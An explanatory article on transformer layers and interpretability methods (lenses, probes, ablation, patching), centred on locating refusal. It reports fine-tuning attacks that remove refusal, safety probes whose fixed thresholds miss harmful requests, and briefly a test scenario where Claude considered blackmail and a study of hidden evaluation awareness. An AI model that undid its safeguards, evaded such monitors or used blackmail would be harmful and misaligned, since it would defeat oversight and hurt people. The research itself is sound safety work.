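# What Different Layers of a Language Model Do, and Where Its Safety Behaviour Is Located

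## What is a layer, and what does it mean to say that a behaviour sits in one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Almost all are transformers, which consist mostly of a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom, passes through each layer in turn, and leaves at the top as a prediction. The layers have the same structure, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Current models have from about two dozen layers to eighty or more.

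Researchers who study how language models work internally want to know whether different layers do different jobs, and whether a given behaviour can be traced to particular layers. Refusal has received much of this attention. Companies train chat models to decline requests for help with crimes, but later training can undo the effect. If refusal depended on ten layers out of thirty-two, a company could monitor those ten, or keep them fixed during later training. Several papers report a range of layers for refusal, but the range means different things in different papers, and readers need to know something about what a layer does to tell these meanings apart.

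### One token's path through the model

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model from Meta, with the request *provide instructions on how to rob a bank*. The model declines. Before the network processes the request, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and adds a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's.

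To process a token such as "bank", the model first looks up a vector for it, called the embedding. In the largest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this vector holds 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

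A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, using multiple heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how strongly the current token should draw on itself and on every token before it, takes a weighted mix of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current position. At "bank", for example, a head might bring in information from an earlier "rob". Heads cannot draw on later tokens, which is the defining restriction of a "decoder-only" transformer. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back to the original size.

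In the notation of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), with h_l for the stream as it enters layer l:

a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_l))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(h_l + a_l))

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

Norm is a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a steady range. The MLP block operates on the stream after the same layer's attention output has been added. A layer's whole contribution is the difference h_(l+1) − h_l, which anyone with access to the model can compute.

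After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The first word of the answer therefore comes from the last position of the input, which is a template token. Information about robbery computed at the "bank" position can affect the answer only if attention carries it to later positions.

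### Why early work stays available

Nothing in the update rule overwrites the stream. Written out over all L layers, the final state is a sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_(L−1) + m_(L−1))

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A vector that layer 5 adds is still a term in the sum at layer 25, unless a layer in between adds its negative. Layer 25 can read that vector directly, and multiplying layer 5's output weights by layer 25's input weights shows how strongly the two layers connect. Layers can also keep information separate by writing it in different directions of the space, but the space is limited. They estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it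 has dimensions. They also saw hints that some attention heads and neurons delete information written by earlier layers.

Their detailed analysis covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. *Talking Heads* later found the same kind of communication between layers in two trained language models, including GPT-2, where layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them.

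Some of the newest models use a modified addition rule. DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) has a residual stream four times the usual width, updated by X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l). F_l is the layer's ordinary computation, A_l selects its input from the wide stream, and C_l spreads its output back. B_l remixes everything already in the stream, so what an early layer wrote survives in blended form. Kimi built its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on "Attention Residuals", which are meant to improve how information flows across layers. The refusal experiments described here used Llama, Qwen, OLMo and similar models, which keep the plain sum. How far the results apply to the newer designs is an open question.

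### Relative depth

A layer's number shows how deep it is in a model only if you know the model's total number of layers. Qwen (2024) lists 28 layers for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and 80 for the 72-billion version. If layers are counted from zero, as in most code, layer 15 is just past the middle of the smaller model (15/28 = 0.54) but in the first fifth of the larger one (15/80 = 0.19). Larger models don't always have more layers, since the 3-billion version has 36, eight more than the 7-billion one.

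Researchers therefore often report relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Others divide each model into thirds. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) does this for three models, so layer 10 counts as "early" in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) but "middle" in Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers).

Dividing a layer's number by the total number of layers puts models on a common scale, but layers at the same fraction may do different work in different models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took six chat models whose refusals they had destroyed and measured how deep they had to restore the original internal state before refusal came back. That depth was layer 31 in Qwen2.5-14B and layer 39 in Yi-1.5-9B. Both models have 48 layers, so the fractions were 0.65 and 0.81.

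### Where refusal comes from in training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. This produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, more than a million of them for Qwen2.5. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Harmlessness is one of the qualities Qwen's reward model scores. Recipes vary between developers. DeepSeek, for example, trains separate specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trains a single model to imitate them all.

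An aligned model here means one that has learned in post-training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to give the requested help, usually opening with a stock phrase such as "I can't".

Customers who adapt a finished model rarely retrain all of it. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), they leave each chosen weight matrix W unchanged and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total.

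Cao and colleagues trained such adapters on Llama for 200 steps, using 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. When asked about the bank again, the model began its answer with a plan for the robbery. When the same amount of training used GSM8K instead, a set of school maths problems, the model still refused.

### Four meanings of "located in layer 15"

Two of the papers that attach a layer range to refusal show how much the underlying measurements differ. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copies weight matrices from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts and finds that, among blocks of MLP layers, layers 8 to 11 have the strongest effect. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) settles on layers 15 to 19 of a 7-billion-parameter model, because fine-tuning shifted the internal states there 25 to 50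 percent more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and because a small classifier could tell from those states whether the model would refuse. The two ranges do not conflict, since they answer different questions. A statement that refusal is "in layer 15" could mean any of the following:

- Readability: the stream at layer 15 contains enough information to tell that the bank request is harmful, or that a refusal is coming.
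- Computation: layer 15 itself works this out and adds the result to the stream.
- Dependence: changing what happens at layer 15 changes whether the model refuses.
- Protection: holding layer 15 fixed during later training preserves the refusal.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

Readability is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on the states at one layer and check whether it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe that succeeds at layer 15 doesn't show which layer added the information. If layer 9 had added the information that the bank request was harmful, it would still be in the sum at layer 15, even if layers 10 to 15 had added nothing about harm. Some of the information is already in the words of the prompt. Lee and colleagues gave a classifier only those words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. (AUROC is the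 chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) Probes inside three base models reached 0.91 to 0.94 on the same prompts, close to the 0.95 to 0.98 for the aligned versions. So most of what such a probe detects was there before anyone trained the model to refuse.

A model may also comply with a request even when a probe can detect from its internal state that the request is harmful. Cao and colleagues fitted probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the AUROC never fell below 0.9987, even in a model that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. The Llama model that planned the heist still carried the information that the request was harmful. This comparison would mean much less with newly trained probes. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026)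 trained new probes on three code-writing models after harmful fine-tuning and also found that harmful and harmless requests remained distinguishable, with late-layer scores above 0.97. However, it notes that a new probe cannot show that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Cao and colleagues also read the probe at the last template token, where the answer begins. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the bank request scored 1.02 at that token in the original model, 1.01 after the maths training and 0.52 after Alpaca. A claim about "layer 15" is therefore ambiguous without the token position, because the signal could be intact at one position and halved at another.

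A layer can also compute something that the output doesn't depend on, because layers add to a shared stream in which one contribution can outweigh another. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tracked how strongly each layer's state favoured refusing words and complying words in models weakened by benign fine-tuning. The refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. Since the stream is a running sum, the rise in the refusal signal suggests that those layers were adding something in favour of refusal, though this kind of reading cannot fully exclude the possibility that the normalisation step rescaled what was already there. In the bank example, such a layer would still add support for "I can't" while the answer opened with a plan. Removing that support would not change the answer, because the compliance signal was stronger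 even with it included.

To test whether a behaviour depends on a layer, researchers have to intervene in the model. Lee and colleagues damaged a copy of a model by training it on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then ran the original and the copy on identical tokens and replaced the copy's state at one layer with the original's, a technique called activation patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the shallow layers did little, but refusal returned fairly abruptly when they patched at around layer 15 to 17. The copy's damaged upper layers could still produce a refusal when they received an undamaged state from the layers below. This is good evidence that refusal depends on that state, but the state at layer 15 includes everything the layers beneath it wrote, so the result concerns the lower half of the model rather than layer 15 alone.

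Freezing the lower half of the model did not preserve its refusals. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack, so that training could alter only layers 18 to 31. The attacked model refused at most 1 percent of harmful test requests, down from 92 to 96 percent in the original. Given the bank request, both models compute exactly the same vectors through layer 17, and the retrained layers above change the answer. When the researchers ran the patching test again, the recovery point had moved up to layer 27 or 28. They cite a precedent from Hase and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that the layer where tracing locates a fact in a language model is not the best layer for changing it.

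The strength of the attack also matters. When the attack used five harmful examples instead of a hundred, freezing the same layers kept Llama's refusal rate at 91 to 96 percent, while the unprotected model's rate fell to 5 percent or less.

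## How do researchers read what a layer represents?

The residual stream at any layer is a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers. Researchers interpret it mainly with lenses and probes. A lens converts the numbers into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, so researchers can read off words and can find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, such as whether a request is harmful, and can detect properties that no single word describes.

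### The logit lens

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist took a model's last step, normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix W_U, applied it to the states of earlier layers, and described the results in *interpreting GPT*. For a state h_l at layer l:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers would add, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l.

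The post examined the predictions at each layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top prediction was often nonsense or a word of the right grammatical type. Predictions then gradually approached the final one, and often came close well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top prediction was "oreceptor" in an earlier layer and later changed to the correct "oregressive". Some correct predictions reached the top only in the very last layers. One was the second "plasma" in a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", even though the model could have copied the word from earlier in the text.

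It is a little surprising that this works, because nothing forces a model to represent "plasma" at layer 20 along the direction that W_U maps to "plasma" at the output. The post points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, in which case the lens would produce gibberish. It offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the existing coordinates is the easiest thing to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make shared coordinates likely but don't guarantee them.

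### When later layers change the coordinates

A model with a two-token vocabulary and two numbers in its residual stream shows what can go wrong. Leave out normalisation, and let W_U read "yes" along (1, 0) and "no" along (0, 1). The state (2, 1) then gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, so

P(yes) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

The state (1, 2) gives 0.27. If the later layers add nothing, the logit lens is exactly right.

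Now suppose that the later layers always swap the two numbers. A middle state of (2, 1) receives an addition of (−1, +1) and arrives at the end as (1, 2), so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.27. The logit lens, applied to the middle state, still gives 0.73. It reports a leaning towards "yes" in a state that leads to "no". Multiplying the middle state by the swap matrix repairs the reading:

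S = [0 1; 1 0], and S(2, 1) = (1, 2), which gives 0.27

The same numbers also describe a model whose middle layer did favour "yes" and whose later layers reversed it. The corrected lens gives 0.27 in both cases. When the reading changes from one layer to the next, the model may have changed its answer or only the coordinates in which it represents that answer. A changed reading alone therefore doesn't show that late layers overturned an earlier answer.

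Coordinates do drift in real models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured which numbers in the stream tend to vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, an open research model. The further apart two layers were, the less these patterns matched. The pattern often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes.

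### The tuned lens

The logit lens hardly works on some models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself, which almost never happened with GPT-2.

The lens was also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text, so in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B its average predictions over many texts differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

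Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. One is the drift in coordinates. The other is that the later layers' additions do not average out to zero, so a lens that drops them loses a constant that the last step relies on. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l at each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

A function that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant is called an affine map. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train A_l and b_l until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the two-token model, A = S and b = (0, 0) would match the final prediction perfectly.

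The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, but did worse the more the layers' states differed. Maps also carried over between related models. On conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, a tuned lens trained on LLaMA did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. In that case at least, fine-tuning left the coordinates largely unchanged.

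The drawback is that training rewards the map for predicting the final output, whether or not the model has reached that output by layer l. In a later comparison on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every input.

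### The Jacobian lens

That comparison comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The researchers measure how a small change to a layer's state alters the final state, instead of training a map to predict the output.

The mathematical object for this is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of the final state changes as the j-th number of the layer's state changes. Because a transformer is non-linear, the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over about 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, over every position t in a sequence, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

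J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. In the two-token model, the final state is always S times the middle state, so the Jacobian is S everywhere and the J-lens gives the correct 0.27.

The J-lens and the tuned lens give different results when the later layers add a constant to every state. If the later layers in the example swap the two numbers and then add (0, 3), the middle state (2, 1) ends up as (1, 5), and the model gives "yes" a probability of only 0.02. The tuned lens would learn the constant and also report 0.02. The J-lens would still report 0.27, because a constant has no effect on a derivative. The J-lens therefore predicts the output less accurately here, but it better shows what this particular state contributed.

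Results on Claude followed the same pattern. Through most of the network, the J-lens predicted the next token worse than either of the other lenses. To test the J-lens on the task it was designed for, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known intermediate word, such as "Mars", that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these words best in all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on multi-step factual questions and word associations, and by a larger one on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelt words.

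Because the J-lens averages over later positions, it also picks up words the model may say some time after the current token. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the averaging keeps only the steady part of a state's influence. An effect that raised a word's score at one later position and lowered it at the next would cancel out. The paper proposes variants of the lens that detect these fluctuating effects.

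### What the Jacobian lens misses

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can only name concepts that fit in a single token. In a test scenario where Claude considered blackmailing someone, the top entries included the fragments "black" and "ext", and the reader had to infer the full words. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led naturally to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the model's states at that point to get a direction for the whole word. This lens recovered "blackmail" as a single word, but like the tuned lens it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

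A readout is also an unordered list, so it may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

A word's absence from the lens readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. In one experiment, Claude read the same past-tense passage after two different questions. When asked for the next word, Claude continued in the correct tense, even though "past" never appeared in the readout. When the question was about the time of the events, which required Claude to name the tense, "past" did appear.

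Readouts from roughly the first third of Claude's layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers do not yet hold anything that could be put into words, or hold it in a form that the averaged Jacobian fails to capture. A variant of the lens, called the R-lens, is meant to read early layers more cleanly. *U-Space* (2026), which studies how models represent uncertainty, tried both lenses and found no improvement in the early layers for its task.

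### Replications of the Jacobian lens

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects the outside commentaries that Anthropic invited on the paper. One commentator, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Working from an advance draft, he and two junior researchers fitted their own J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts.

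Nanda (2026) reports mixed results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The multilingual and misspelling tests replicated, and he also counts word association as a success, despite low scores. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks may have been due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model. The multi-step factual test was meant to show that the model passed through an intermediate step. It initially appeared to be a weak success, but a comparison undercut this result, because replacing the direction for the final answer changed the output more than replacing the direction for the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related in the model anyway.

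Nanda accepts the paper's main claims and recommends the J-lens over the logit lens, but he expects many false positives and thinks the method is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. He also questions the usual account of why it works. In the paper's tests, a J-lens restricted to the current position was only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage came from including later tokens rather than from correcting the coordinates. Anthropic's researchers report, however, that even the restricted version reads earlier layers better than the logit lens when judged by eye.

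An attempt to find the same advantage in GPT-2 failed. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and almost all of the 23 in the medium one. This is unsurprising, since the J-lens is also poor at next-token prediction in Claude. The J-lens also did worse on the following few tokens, which is more surprising because averaging over later positions should help there. But the test used only 30 to 150 text sequences and did not look for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in small models.

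When the J-lens outperforms the plain projection, the margin can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for true answers that the model held internally but did not give, counting an answer as present if it ranked in the top ten. The J-lens found 25 cases and the plain projection found 21. In the other four, the answer ranked 8th or 9th under the J-lens and between 17th and 21st under the plain projection, so a looser cut-off would have erased the difference.

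Further replications should take little effort. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. For a new model, a J-lens built from 10 prompts works nearly as well as one built from 1,000.

### Linear probes

Most of the evidence about refusal comes from probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

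P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w define a direction in the residual stream, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. To find w and b, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the states at one layer and one token position, and fit a logistic regression. Cao and colleagues fitted each probe on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and held out 288 of each for testing.

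Probes still work when coordinates change between layers, provided that researchers fit a new probe at each layer. In the swapped two-token model, a probe on the middle layer would learn that the second number counts towards "yes". But fitting a probe requires labelled data, and the probe tests only for the property that was labelled.

A weak probe does not prove that the information is missing, because the researchers may have had too few labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes that read all the layers at once to tell true factual statements from false ones in seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Getting halfway from guessing to the best achievable score took about 240 labels in the 72-billion-parameter model and about 8,200 in the half-billion-parameter model. With only a few hundred labels, someone could conclude that the small model does not represent truth when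 the probe had too little training data.

### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. The curve plots the share of harmful examples caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold.

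Suppose three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmful ones score 6, 7 and 8. In all nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, the harmful one scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. A threshold of 4.5 sorts every request correctly.

After some fine-tuning, the harmful requests score 3.5, 4 and 6, and the harmless scores don't change. All nine pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC is still 1. But the old threshold now misses two of the three harmful requests. Lowering it to 3.2 would catch them all. The AUROC would drop only if a harmful request scored below a harmless one. If the lowest harmful score were 2.5 instead of 3.5, for example, eight of the nine pairs would be in order and the AUROC would be 0.89.

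Cao and colleagues saw this in real models. They applied the original probe at the last template token in the fine-tuned versions that had become more willing to help with harmful requests. The AUROC never fell below 0.981, but at the original threshold the probe missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones. Lee and colleagues found a worse failure after harmful fine-tuning, where using the original threshold classified at most 60 percent of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests.

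For this reason Cao and colleagues also report d′, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. In the example above, d′ falls from 5 to about 2.1 while the AUROC stays at 1. AUROC can show that a signal still exists even after a monitoring system with a fixed threshold has stopped working.

Researchers can also use a lens as a detector by choosing a set of words and adding up their scores, though its accuracy depends heavily on which words they choose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict when a model would emit a marker of test awareness. A readout modelled on Anthropic's had a median AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, while one with a longer word list had a median of 0.72.

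### What a high score can hide

Researchers have several ways to check whether a high-scoring probe has found what they think it has. The most basic is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure, and score the probe on new examples. The score should drop to about 0.5. If it doesn't, the procedure is producing the result, perhaps because someone tried many layers and picked the one that scored best on the test data. The check uses new examples because a probe's score on its own training data means very little when it has many more weights than examples. Cao and colleagues, for instance, fitted each probe on 864 requests, while a state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. With that many weights, some setting will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the "harmful" labels were assigned at random.

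Researchers next check whether a classifier that sees only the prompt's words scores as well as the probe. If it does, the probe may have found nothing more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical baseline. It represents each prompt by how often each word occurs, gives rare words more weight, and fits the same kind of classifier to these counts as the probe uses on activations. The paper also tests baselines that use short runs of letters, which worked best, and prompt length. Lee and colleagues' probes beat their words-only classifier in 67 of 72 tests.

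Many publicly available safety datasets are easy in this way. Wu and Wei found that on several of them a probe scores almost perfectly with only 32 labels. They built harder datasets from pairs of requests that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks which makes passable stage money. A probe can't tell these apart just by detecting that a request mentions printers or money.

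Researchers also test probes on new datasets, because a probe may have learned the style of one collection. Cao and colleagues took harmful requests from two sets of safety tests and harmless ones from two sets of everyday instructions, so the groups could differ in tone and length as well as harmfulness. When they tried requests from other sources, the probes were weaker from the start, but the contrast between the two token positions remained. Word-count classifiers also do worse on new material. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that they do well on some safety benchmarks when the same telltale words appear in training and testing, and much worse when researchers hold those words back. A probe that scores just as well under these conditions has probably learned more than keywords.

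For claims about safety training, the most informative comparison is between the aligned model and its base model. Lee and colleagues found that base models separated the prompts almost as well as the aligned versions did, which they could not have learned from an aligned model's probe score alone.

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is present. The two-token model could have a third number in its stream, set to 5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. If no later layer read that number and W_U ignored it, a probe would detect harm perfectly, but the number would have no influence on whether the model answers "yes" or "no". Real models also contain much readable information that has no obvious bearing on the behaviour under study. Cao and colleagues could also train a probe at the last template token to tell longer requests from shorter ones, with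 an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, although length is an unlikely reason for the models to refuse a request.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of a concept's representation can affect a model's answer more than the rest does. They took the average state that a concept produces, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the resulting vector in two. A combination of 16 J-lens directions made up one part, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, and the remainder made up the other. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its answer by swapping one part or the other at equal strength. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the large part.

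## How do researchers test whether a layer causes a behaviour?

In the concept-swapping experiment on Claude, researchers did more than read a state. They made an intervention, which means they changed the state and then checked the answer. Researchers can also intervene by deleting a layer, running layers in a different order, copying a state from one run into another, pushing a state in a chosen direction, or moving weights between models. These interventions support different conclusions about what a behaviour depends on.

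### Deleting and swapping layers

In zero ablation, researchers delete layer l by setting its contribution to zero, so that h_(l+1) = h_l and the next layer receives the stream unchanged. In mean ablation, they replace the contribution with its average over many texts, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt. In resample ablation, they replace it with the contribution from a different prompt. All three methods also work on a single attention head or MLP block.

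Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn and ran the altered models on ordinary text. They recorded how often the top prediction stayed the same, how much the entropy (the spread of the probabilities) changed, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical.

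Researchers also swapped neighbouring layers, running layer l+1 before layer l. A swap keeps every weight in use, so any damage comes from the change in order. Layers in the middle of the network tolerated both deletion and swapping fairly well, and swapping did less harm.

If deleting a layer changes the output, the rest of the model depended on something that layer supplied, but the test does not show what. A model that stops refusing because it now produces gibberish provides no evidence about refusal, so Lee and colleagues count a refusal only if the text also passes a fluency check. Researchers can also miss a real loss of refusal if they measure only average next-token agreement. Refusals are rare in ordinary text, so a model could lose them entirely and still score well.

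### When later layers compensate

Deleting an important layer sometimes has little effect because later layers make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. It measured two effects for each attention block. The direct effect is how much the block's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers ablate the block and let the later layers respond.

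For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although it should be at least as large if ablation also disrupts the later layers. When the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

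The general name for this is self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it for individual attention heads in several model families, though the amount varied widely from one token to the next. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up for the other 0.3.

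Part of the repair involves no other layer at all. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Ablation usually shortens the stream, so the factor drops to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a head's direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a two percent rescaling offsets more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

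Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem, because an output of exactly zero may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. In one model, zeroing a head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. The model had no later layers to respond, so the increase came from the normalisation alone. Resampling inserts more realistic values, but the result depends on which prompt they come from, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 prompts.

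Layers also oppose each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between the two averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Deleting a layer therefore also removes the correction it would have triggered, so the measured effect depends on both layers.

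A behaviour can also depend on several components at once, without any of them compensating for the loss of another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines two tasks that require a model to track a changing state. In one task, removing a single attention connection in layer 22 eliminated 94 percent of the effect being studied. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24 percent of the effect, but a route of four connections accounted for 69 percent.

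### Causal tracing

Unlike deletion, activation patching restores part of a damaged run. The technique is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

The last of these names comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method takes three runs:

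1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store its state at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model loses some information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace the state at one token and one layer with the stored clean state. The remaining layers then run as usual.

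The total effect of the noise is the difference in the probability of the correct answer between the first two runs, and the indirect effect of the restored state is the difference between the last two. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

As with the refusal patches, a clean state at layer 15 also includes the contributions of the layers below. Meng and colleagues therefore patched the MLP and attention blocks separately. At the subject's last token, MLP contributions restored up to 6.6 points and attention contributions only 1.6.

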